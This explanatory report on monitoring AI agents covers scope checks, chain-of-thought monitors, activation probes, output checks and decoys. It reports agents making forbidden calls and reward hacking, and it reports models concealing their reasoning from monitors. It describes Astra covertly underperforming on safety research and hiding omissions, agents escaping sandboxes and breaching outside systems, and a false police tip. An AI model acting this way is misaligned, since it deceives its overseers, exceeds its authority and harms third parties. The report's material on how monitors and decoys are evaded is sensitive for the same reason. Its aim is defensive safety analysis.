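Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. They ran 13 models on the tasks and checked the tool calls against a list of forbidden calls. The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks made at least one forbidden call in 43% to 61% of runs. The shortcuts were usually unnecessary, because on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without a forbidden call.

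Cao and colleagues had three language models judge whether the first violating call in each of 600 runs served the task. By majority vote, 97.4% did. This evidence is only exploratory, since no person checked the verdicts and the judges barely agreed on which calls were the exceptions. But if the figure is even roughly right, a monitor that only checks goals would miss nearly all of these violations.

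The 43% to 61% range shouldn't be taken as a rate for everyday work, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting and revised many of them when test agents overstepped too rarely. In a manual check of 20 tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 14.

A monitor therefore has to check the permitted scope as well as the goal. Cao and colleagues divide scope into the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, how far it may extend the task and how long its actions may continue. An hourly job left in a scheduler would exceed the limit on duration. Scope checks can also give an earlier warning than goal checks. Unauthorised reading tended to happen in the first half of a run, so a monitor could have raised an alert when the agent read the board minutes, before it sent the email.

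Checking scope alone isn't enough either. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email could email the records to a stranger. Copty and colleagues also point out that authorised calls can serve an unintended purpose.

Someone also has to define the scope in a form that a monitor can use. Copty and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. A language model that read the company's policies and the agent's instructions in their original form had an F1 score of only 8% at recognising harmless-looking requests outside the agent's role. The score rose to 76% when the model received a profile extracted from the same documents. The researchers designed both the profiles and the test, so an independent trial might show a smaller gain.

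Some limits on what an agent may do aren't written down. In one of Cao and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to run a scheduling poll, close it after four votes and report the winning time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, then sent calendar invitations in the user's name and listed them among its completed work. The benchmark counts the invitations as a violation, but some users would welcome them. Unless the user or the company has said beforehand whether the agent may send them, a monitor can only guess or ask.

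## Does an agent's reasoning reveal its intent?

In the customer table example, a backup and a theft began with the same two calls, so a monitor couldn't tell them apart by the agent's actions until the data left. The agent's chain of thought might reveal the difference sooner. An agent making a backup might write that the company needs a second copy off site, while one stealing the data might write that it should move the table to the outside server before anyone notices. A monitor that read the thief's reasoning before the first call could raise an alert while the data was still safe.

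Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the agent writes down the thoughts that shape its actions and the monitor reads them in time to interrupt it.

### From a line of reasoning to an alert

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads an agent's reasoning. OpenAI runs one on its own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, it checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

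In the case of the agent that deleted thirty backups, a monitor might receive the user's request, the error about the full disk, and the agent's remark that clearing old backups would make room. It might be instructed to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the agent is to exceed what the user authorised. If the company has set the alert threshold at 70 and the monitor's rating is 85, the harness raises an alert.

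The threshold is hard to choose because agents consider many actions they never take. An agent might write, "I could delete the old backups, but the user hasn't agreed to that," and then ask the user. A monitor that gave this reasoning a score of 75 would flag the agent even though it behaved well. Raising the threshold to 80 would avoid that false alarm, but it would also miss agents that mention a harmful step only in passing.

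The backup agent mentioned deletion five seconds before it deleted anything, but D, the time of the alert, depends on when the monitor reads the text. For internal Codex traffic, OpenAI's monitor runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. The backup agent's turn ended long after the deletion. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, which would help with turns that last for hours but not with this one.

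To use those five seconds, a harness would have to hold the delete call until a monitor had read the reasoning that preceded it. The blocking judges described earlier do hold calls, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't give them the agent's private reasoning. A separate monitor at OpenAI does read that reasoning, but usually after the call has run.

### Models that wrote down their plans

Much of the early evidence comes from models that cheated on coding tasks during training. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such models often stated their plans outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

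The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a model that was asked to write a complex function. The model noticed that the tests checked only whether the program finished successfully, and wrote a function that did nothing but return "true". In another case, a model had to work around a missing data-analysis library, Pandas. It built an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files with stand-ins that did nothing, until all the tests passed.

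OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, as the monitor, and it detected cheating better with the full chain of thought than with the actions alone. This makes sense because a stand-in file may look like ordinary unfinished code. A person would have to read thousands of lines to discover that it isn't, while one sentence of reasoning can explain why the file is there.

OpenAI then penalised models for reasoning about cheating. The models stopped writing down their plans but continued most of the cheating. To see why training can have this effect, suppose a hack always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, and a model loses 1 point for writing down a plan to hack. A model then scores 0 if it writes down its plan and hacks, 0.3 on average if it works honestly, and 1 if it hacks without writing down its plan, so hacking is still the best choice as long as the model doesn't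 write down its plan.

Training might still remove both the thought and the behaviour. In this calculation, honest work would be the best choice if the penalty also applied to silent hacks. But a monitor that depends on the reasoning can't apply that penalty, because it misses silent hacks.

OpenAI therefore avoids using its monitors to set rewards. NDTV Profit reports that when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. This preserves the evidence, but training continues to reward a successful hack until someone repairs the task.

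### How easily can a monitor read a model?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a property of the model called monitorability, which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats equally often but doesn't write down its intention.

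In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds of test for it:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- A process test checks whether a monitor can tell how the model reached its answer.
- An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor can detect some feature of the result, such as a program that cheats its tests.

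The intervention test comes closest to testing intent, because the researchers know what changed the model's behaviour and can check whether the reasoning mentions that cause. In ordinary work, nobody has this information. If an agent gives a plausible reason for contacting a server, the monitor can't check whether it was the real reason by rerunning the agent's history without the planted instruction.

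OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale then in use didn't appear to reduce monitorability much.

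The findings also suggested that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model would be easier to monitor but would need more computing power to do the same work. A company could choose it for jobs where an undetected mistake would be expensive.

### What is known about OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is a test on real work. The company extended the system after the Hugging Face intrusion and described it in October 2026. When the first reviewing model flags a run, a second agent investigates. It can read the coding agent's full history, including parts that no longer fit in the coding agent's context, and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, another stage compares the conversation with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. The extra stages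 help separate a real plan from an idea the coding agent considered and dropped, because the investigator can check what happened next.

OpenAI did not publish detection rates with this description, but it reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of that advantage came from the instructions, which the company had tuned for Sol. False alarms are still common enough that alerts from internal Codex traffic don't page anyone.

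Monitors have caught at least one incident during live work. In September 2026, a model in training used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up web addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI also says, based on a replay of the recorded behaviour, that its present system would have alerted staff before the Hugging Face breach.

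Some plans become visible only over a long stretch of reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and began monitoring whole trajectories before restoring access for a limited group.

Some harm, like the loss of the thirty backups, involves no bad intent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an internal agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts. A monitor looking for deception would probably find none in that reasoning, so it would also need a scope check.

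### Models that can change what they write

The results from 2025 may already be out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included more than 13,000 tasks measuring whether the model could control its own chain of thought. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to modify it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

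This measures ability, so it doesn't show how often Astra alters its reasoning without being asked. But the earlier models would have had trouble hiding a plan even when told to, which was a large part of the case for trusting their reasoning.

Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read its reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. In those runs, a chain-of-thought monitor can do no better than a tool-call monitor.

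OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the model's reasoning, such as a plan disguised as remarks about something else, and takes this as a hint that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long and difficult intrusion would still leave readable plans, but a single destructive command might not.

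The trend has continued since then. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors that look at reasoning and actions together could for now catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called monitorability a core part of the company's strategy that "has no good substitute now".

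Falling monitorability also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often. But the count of flags is

flags = harmful runs × recall + harmless runs × false positive rate

so it also falls if the monitor's recall falls. If false alarms were negligible, a model that misbehaved just as often as Sol while the monitor caught half as much of it would produce the same result. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects restrictions better, so the favourable reading isn't baseless, but the flags alone can't settle it.

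A model that can hide its reasoning doesn't always do so. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside parties during simulated security work. Astra completed an attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. In those runs, a monitor could have found evidence that Astra knew the limits before it crossed them.

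### Work left undone

The strongest counterexample so far involves no attack. In August 2026, some of OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

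OpenAI built a test to measure the effect, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The researchers took coding projects and made two versions of each, with the same technical content. They changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They then graded Astra's work against a checklist it couldn't see.

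Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Sol showed essentially no gap. To find out whether the reasoning explained the difference, OpenAI removed runs in stages:

| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
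| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked for a stated decision to withhold help would have found runs that account for only 0.3 points of the 5-point gap left after refusals, or about 6%. Most of the gap was in runs where Astra expressed some ethical doubt, perhaps only briefly, but never wrote that it would do less.

So the ethical doubt in the reasoning was a clue, but it would make a poor alarm. In employees' everyday use of Codex, 7.9% of the chains of thought on safety-relevant tasks expressed such doubt, while Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. In 10,000 such tasks, a monitor for doubt would raise about 790 alerts, and a monitor for explicit decisions to withhold help would raise about 25. Nobody knows how many of the 790 would involve poor work. Companies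 should also want agents to express doubt, and treating it as misconduct might lead developers to train it out of the written reasoning.

Two of Astra's stated decisions illustrate the behaviour. In an experiment on training a model to evade monitors, Astra decided not to offer a fix for some code because the fix might move the experiment forward, and it didn't tell the researcher. In another case, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

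It is unclear whether this counts as hidden intent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that Astra treats the tasks as questionable but avoids refusing openly, which would be a simpler explanation than strategy. Telling Astra to be careful increased the gap by 50%, which fits that explanation. OpenAI found no evidence in a large collection of reasoning records that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically, though it couldn't rule out motives that the records didn't show. If Williams is right, there may have been no plan for a monitor to find. Training had made the model less effective in certain contexts, and the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning.

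A tool-call monitor would also have had trouble here, because the harm came from work that Astra didn't do, so there was no call to block. The researchers found the problem by looking at results. One project on model sabotage had stalled for days with Astra but moved quickly once they switched to another model.

### Probes that read activations

If the text can leave out what matters, a monitor might look inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model's state or its next step. In its simplest form, it calculates

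p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the list of activations, or of features computed from them, and p is the estimated probability. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. For instance, they can fit them to separate many examples of a model about to call a tool from many of it about to answer directly. A probe can sometimes make a usable prediction before the model has finished its chain of thought.

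In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) applied probes to agents' tool use in two publicly downloadable models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and the other estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. Both use activations from just before the step, so a monitor could have the result before the call runs.

Tatsat and Shater first convert the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can then label some of the features and see what a warning was based on. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the main test data, but their warnings were harder to explain.

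The last three rows below follow from the published counts of correct and incorrect predictions:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-need accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool-risk accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls identified | 49 of 69 (71%) | 61 of 89 (69%) |
| Other calls wrongly labelled high risk | 2.2% | 3.3% |

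Nearly nine calls in ten were low risk, so labeling every call low risk would be almost as accurate as using the tool-risk probe. The probe did find about 70% of the high-risk calls, all of which that baseline would miss. But at a false positive rate of 2.2% per call, about 99% of harmless 200-call runs would contain at least one false alert if the errors were independent.

Neither probe detects intent. The tool-need probe learned from reference runs that recorded the right next step. The risk labels came from groups of keywords, and "high risk" covered logging in, sending messages out and running dangerous commands. An agent could therefore get the same label for sending a customer table to the company's real backup site as for sending it to a thief. The features behind the risk warnings included passwords and authentication, which suggests that the probe responds partly to the subject of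 the conversation.

In one result, a model's activations did contain information that its behaviour didn't show. When GPT-OSS replayed held-out tasks, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. In about three quarters of those failures, the probe had indicated that a tool was needed. A similar probe might help detect an agent that skips necessary work, as Astra did, but nobody has shown that this works for deliberate omissions. It would also raise many false alerts, since the GPT-OSS probe indicated a need for a tool on 23% of the steps that didn't need one.

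OpenAI uses probes as a first filter for some of its traffic. It sets them to catch as many concerning cases as possible, and a reviewing model then examines whatever they flag. The company is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag.

The random 5% sample catches few of the harmful cases that the probes miss. If the probes flag 80% of harmful activity, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer only to 81%. It is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three harmful cases in the sample, there are probably about 60 in all the activity the probes passed, plus any that the reviewer overlooked.

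### The cost of reading reasoning

A probe takes little extra computing because the model already computes its activations. A reviewing model takes more because it has to read the agent's text, which may be long. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its whole monitoring system, including the probes and the investigating agents, added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The figure varied widely between kinds of work.

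OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored half, monitoring would add 10% to the total computing needed to run its models.

Using probes to choose what the reviewer reads can reduce the cost, but harmful activity that the probes miss will usually go unread. Suppose that reviewing everything would add 20% to the bill. If probes flagged 10% of the activity and the reviewer also read a random 5% of the rest, it would read 14.5% of the total and add about 3%. Internal Codex traffic and OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs go straight to the reviewer, so they don't get this saving.

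### Who has access to the reasoning

The company that runs a model can read its full chain of thought and its activations. A customer who uses the model over the internet usually sees less. The Codex harness, for example, receives a summary of the reasoning. The customer could require the agent to state a purpose with every tool call, but the agent would write that statement for a reader, so it would be weaker evidence of intent than private reasoning.

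Customers may get some protection from the provider's own monitor. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring system on external use of its most cyber-capable models when those models use tools. The system can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's security team, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers one of the company's programming interfaces but not another. It may also have less context when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data.

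A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can read both the model's text and its activations, as Tatsat and Shater did. An attacker who downloads the same model has the same access but no reason to monitor it for anyone else's benefit.

A company whose servers are broken into by somebody else's agent can't see the agent's reasoning or activations, which stay on the computers that run the model. It can see the commands that reach its machines, the connections they open and the changes they make.

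## What do outputs and effects reveal, and when?

A company that can't read an agent's reasoning can still check what the agent produces and changes. These signals don't depend on the agent's route. The agent with the planted instruction to copy a customer list had 162 routes to the outside storage site, and on every one of them the list left the network. The drawback is timing, because many effects become visible only once the harm has begun:

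| Signal | Example | When the alert comes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | "Backup complete", but the disk holds no new backup | At the end of the run, after any harm |
| Changed files and accounts | Thirty backups missing, or a new administrator account | After the change, though perhaps before anyone uses the account |
| Data leaving the network | A customer list on its way to an unknown site | As the transfer starts |
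| Use of a decoy | A login attempt with a fake password | Often before the harm, if the agent finds the decoy |

### Final answers

An agent's answer can look right even when the agent has not used its tools. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. A simple grader that looked for words from a reference text in each answer gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%. Gurram then checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, made the right changes and reported values that the tools had returned. Only 5.6% of the same runs passed. The model had run no tool in 94% of the runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

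The harness was partly responsible. If the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call.

The stricter check requires knowing the correct result, which Gurram could compute because the tools were simulated. A company usually can't do that for new work. Gurram also tested a cheaper monitor that reads only what the agent has already produced. It has three layers:

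1. The first counts errors and withholds the agent's answer at the second failed or invalid tool call.
2. The second looks for words that express uncertainty in the agent's reasoning. It logs them but takes no action.
3. The third withholds the answer if it contains a number that appears in no tool result.

The monitor uses no language model and takes about 7 millionths of a second per run. To test it, Gurram ran agents on the same tasks with and without it. With GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks, the share that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld the answer on 33.5% of tasks, and withholding answers always reduces the number of wrong ones. Withholding the same share at random would have left

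55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

Only the error counter was useful for choosing which answers to withhold. It withheld 139 answers, and the unmonitored agent had been wrong on 85% of those tasks. The number check withheld 62, and the unmonitored agent had been wrong on only 24% of those. Some of the check's mistakes came from treating list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

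Even this modest benefit depends on the simple grader. On the 475 tasks that Gurram could grade strictly, the monitor did worse than chance at picking out wrong answers. The unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor withheld an answer, but it would have been wrong on about 130 of 186 tasks chosen at random. Some of that difference comes from variation between runs. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the monitor reduced false claims for every model that called tools, but Gurram has withdrawn that finding.

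The most important result for interruption concerns calls that are well formed but wrong. In a separate experiment, Gurram changed one argument of the agent's first call after the model had written it. For example, when London was replaced with Manchester, the call ran normally and returned Manchester's weather. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

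The error counter fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with altered calls and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks with unaltered calls, so it didn't detect the alteration. The number check would find little either, since the temperature in the answer does appear in a tool result. Comparing the city in the call with the city in the user's request would check for this failure directly. Such a check separated altered runs from clean ones in a replay, but partly because of how Gurram constructed the test.

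The agent that deleted thirty backups would also have passed all three layers. It hit only one error, the full disk, before the deletion. Its closing message contained no numbers, and its reasoning showed no doubt. The models in this test are old, and the harness caused many errors by not telling them which arguments each tool accepts. When they had that information, the error counter fired on just 2.7% of runs, so it would probably have even fewer errors to count in a modern harness.

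### Changed files and accounts

A state check compares a system before and after the agent's work. It would find thirty backups missing whether the agent deleted them through the shell, deleted them with a script or overwrote them. A company seldom knows exactly what the system should look like afterwards, but it can list changes that a job should never make. A backup job, for instance, should not reduce the number of good backups, create an administrator account or add an entry to the scheduler.

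An alert about a deletion always comes after H, the time of the harm, no matter how often the check runs. But a new account does no damage until someone uses it. Suppose an agent creates an administrator account at 40 seconds and uses it to copy the payroll at 100 seconds. A check that runs every 30 seconds would find the account by 70 seconds at the latest, leaving at least 30 seconds to disable it. The hourly job described earlier could take up to an hour to find it.

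State checks are most useful for detecting changes that make later harm possible. They also produce false alerts, because installing ordinary software can create accounts and scheduled jobs too. The monitor therefore needs information on whether the user asked for an installation.

Running a command on a copy of the workspace first, as Caper does, shows what the command would change on the company's own machines before it runs for real.

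### Data leaving the network

Whether a check on outgoing data comes in time depends partly on how much data has to leave. Suppose an agent uploads a 2-gigabyte customer table at 10 megabytes per second, and the monitor raises an alert once 100 megabytes have gone to an unfamiliar address. If the alert comes after 10 seconds and the network cuts the connection 5 seconds later, 150 megabytes, or 7.5% of the table, will have left. A stolen password fits into a single message, so a monitor that measures volume wouldn't detect it. To protect the password, the network has to hold the message until something has checked it.

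Monitoring outputs is easiest where nothing should leave the system. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An alert on any outside connection would have had almost no false positives, because no legitimate part of the tests needed one.

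Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment itself. In a security effort that began in April, it set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, but these break-ins started in an outside partner's test environment. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic gives no error rates for the classifier.

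Agents that need the web are harder to contain. A company can restrict which addresses they open, but in some of Anthropic's tests Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A list of approved sites also doesn't distinguish between reading a page and submitting a form on it. Browsers usually send these as different kinds of request, so a gateway that can read the traffic could let pages load and hold submissions for approval.

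### Decoys that no task should touch

A decoy is a file, password or server that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. A company might leave a fake administrator password in a settings file and raise an alert when anyone tries to log in with it. The password opens nothing, so the attempt itself does no harm, and the alert may come well before the agent reaches real data.

Logging in with a decoy credential is stronger evidence of an attack than reading it. Sophos saw Claude list the credentials stored on a Windows machine, and any decoy stored there would have appeared in the list. Even a login isn't conclusive, because an improvising agent whose own password has expired might try any password it finds.

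In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that also identify the software behind an attack. One poses as a server that issues login keys for electrical substations. To get the keys, a visitor has to name the model it runs on and write several short texts, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change, so an agent seeking the keys has a reason to comply.

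The system first checks the names an agent declares. Many agents start with the name of a retired model, so the system takes the first name that has the right format and isn't on a list of common false ones. If there is no such name, it compares how often short sequences of letters appear in the agent's writing and in samples from known models.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this with 15 candidate models and seven kinds of attack. On two decoy services, the combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with 36% to 54% using writing style alone and about 7% by guessing.

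Another decoy identifies the harness. Some harnesses mask part of a password before the model reads it, so a login attempt with a shortened password narrows down the candidates. The service also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness times out. These and similar clues identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about its model. In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction:

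| How the system identifies the model | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name if the system has writing samples for that model, otherwise style | 100% | 79% |

The last row probably overstates how well the system resists lying. The system had no writing samples from any of the three models falsely named in the test, so it rejected those names and used the style instead. An agent that claimed to be a model the system did have samples from would have passed as that model.

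Identifying an agent's model and harness doesn't establish its intent. The same model and harness could be working for a thief or for a security tester hired by the company. Pasquini and colleagues told every agent to attack, so their test included no harmless visitors and can't give a false positive rate. Knowing the model may still help if a provider runs it, because the company knows whom to ask for the agent's reasoning.

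Identification also takes longer than detection. The first request to a decoy is enough to trigger an alert, but in one recorded run, the agent took about a minute to write the five texts that the service required.

A decoy works only if the agent touches it. Suppose a company has 200 servers, 5 of them decoys, and an intruding agent tries 10 at random. It has about a 23% chance of touching at least one decoy. An agent that already knows where the customer table is may not touch any.

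Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognised publicly available decoy software 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. Clumsy decoys are easy to recognise. Agents gave their model's true name in 14 of 15 runs with the form, but in none of the 30 runs in which the researchers replaced it with a planted instruction to report the name. Every agent recognised that instruction as an attempt to manipulate it.

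### A false tip that took 72 days to find

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

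Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter thus prevented the harm that Anthropic's monitoring had missed. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic found the tip while reviewing old transcripts for another reason. It had started checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins disclosed in July, the earliest of which dated from April. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting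 material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The company also looked for milder behaviour. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the review expanded to tests that use real websites and to internal work and training environments with internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the results into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using the URL shorteners mentioned above. Anthropic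 says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

Several of them show an agent trying another method after an error. ITmedia describes Claude Mythos Preview trying to run a scientific analysis with a public tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, Claude found a script on the site that could fetch files from the server, used it to read the site's code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands. It then did its calculation on the university's server. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

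In another case, a practice copy of a government application form wouldn't open, so an unreleased model went to the real site and submitted the form there. The final answer might have looked like a success in both cases, but the evidence of a problem was in where the work took place.

After-the-fact review can be slow partly because companies don't read everything. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling is a reasonable way to find habits but a poor way to find a single false tip. If a company reviews 5% of runs at random and always recognises a harmful action when it reads one, it has a 5% chance of finding an action that happened in one run, but a 64% chance of finding at least one example of an action that happened in twenty runs (1 − 0.95²⁰).

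Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), it also turned off internet access in all internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Turning off access shows that the company had little trust in its existing monitoring to act in time.

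### Holding effects back, limiting repeats and repairing damage

An effect signal can prevent harm if something delays the effect long enough to check it. A system can hold an email in an outbox or a form before submission, and it can delay a deletion for a grace period, as Railway now does. If an outbox holds each message for ten minutes and a monitor takes two minutes to raise an alert, a person has eight minutes to cancel the message. Harmless messages also arrive ten minutes late, so a company might delay only messages to new addresses.

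Holding an action's effect also protects against an agent's honest mistakes. ITmedia reports that Haiku was told to fill in a form but not submit it. The model pressed the button that submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page first. A harness that held all submissions would have provided that confirmation step.

An alert can prevent repeats of an action even when nothing can block the first one's effect. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. If an agent had sent them five minutes apart, and the first had triggered an alert that took 12 minutes to stop the run, three applications would have gone out instead of 20.

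A record of effects also makes repair possible, because a company can use it to work out which files to restore, which accounts to close and whom to notify. Some leaks can't be reversed, though. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make a leaked customer list private again.

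## What did monitors see in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

OpenAI asked its agents to complete ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and suspected that Hugging Face held the benchmark's solutions or details of its scoring. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied private benchmark files and four code repositories.

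Much of the activity passed through Artifactory, an internal server that OpenAI provided so agents could install software without direct internet access. But the agents used it to leave one another messages and to reach outside sites.

The technical report by OpenAI, along with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes these signals (times are in UTC):

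| Date | Signal | How staff read it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know its significance | None that OpenAI reports |
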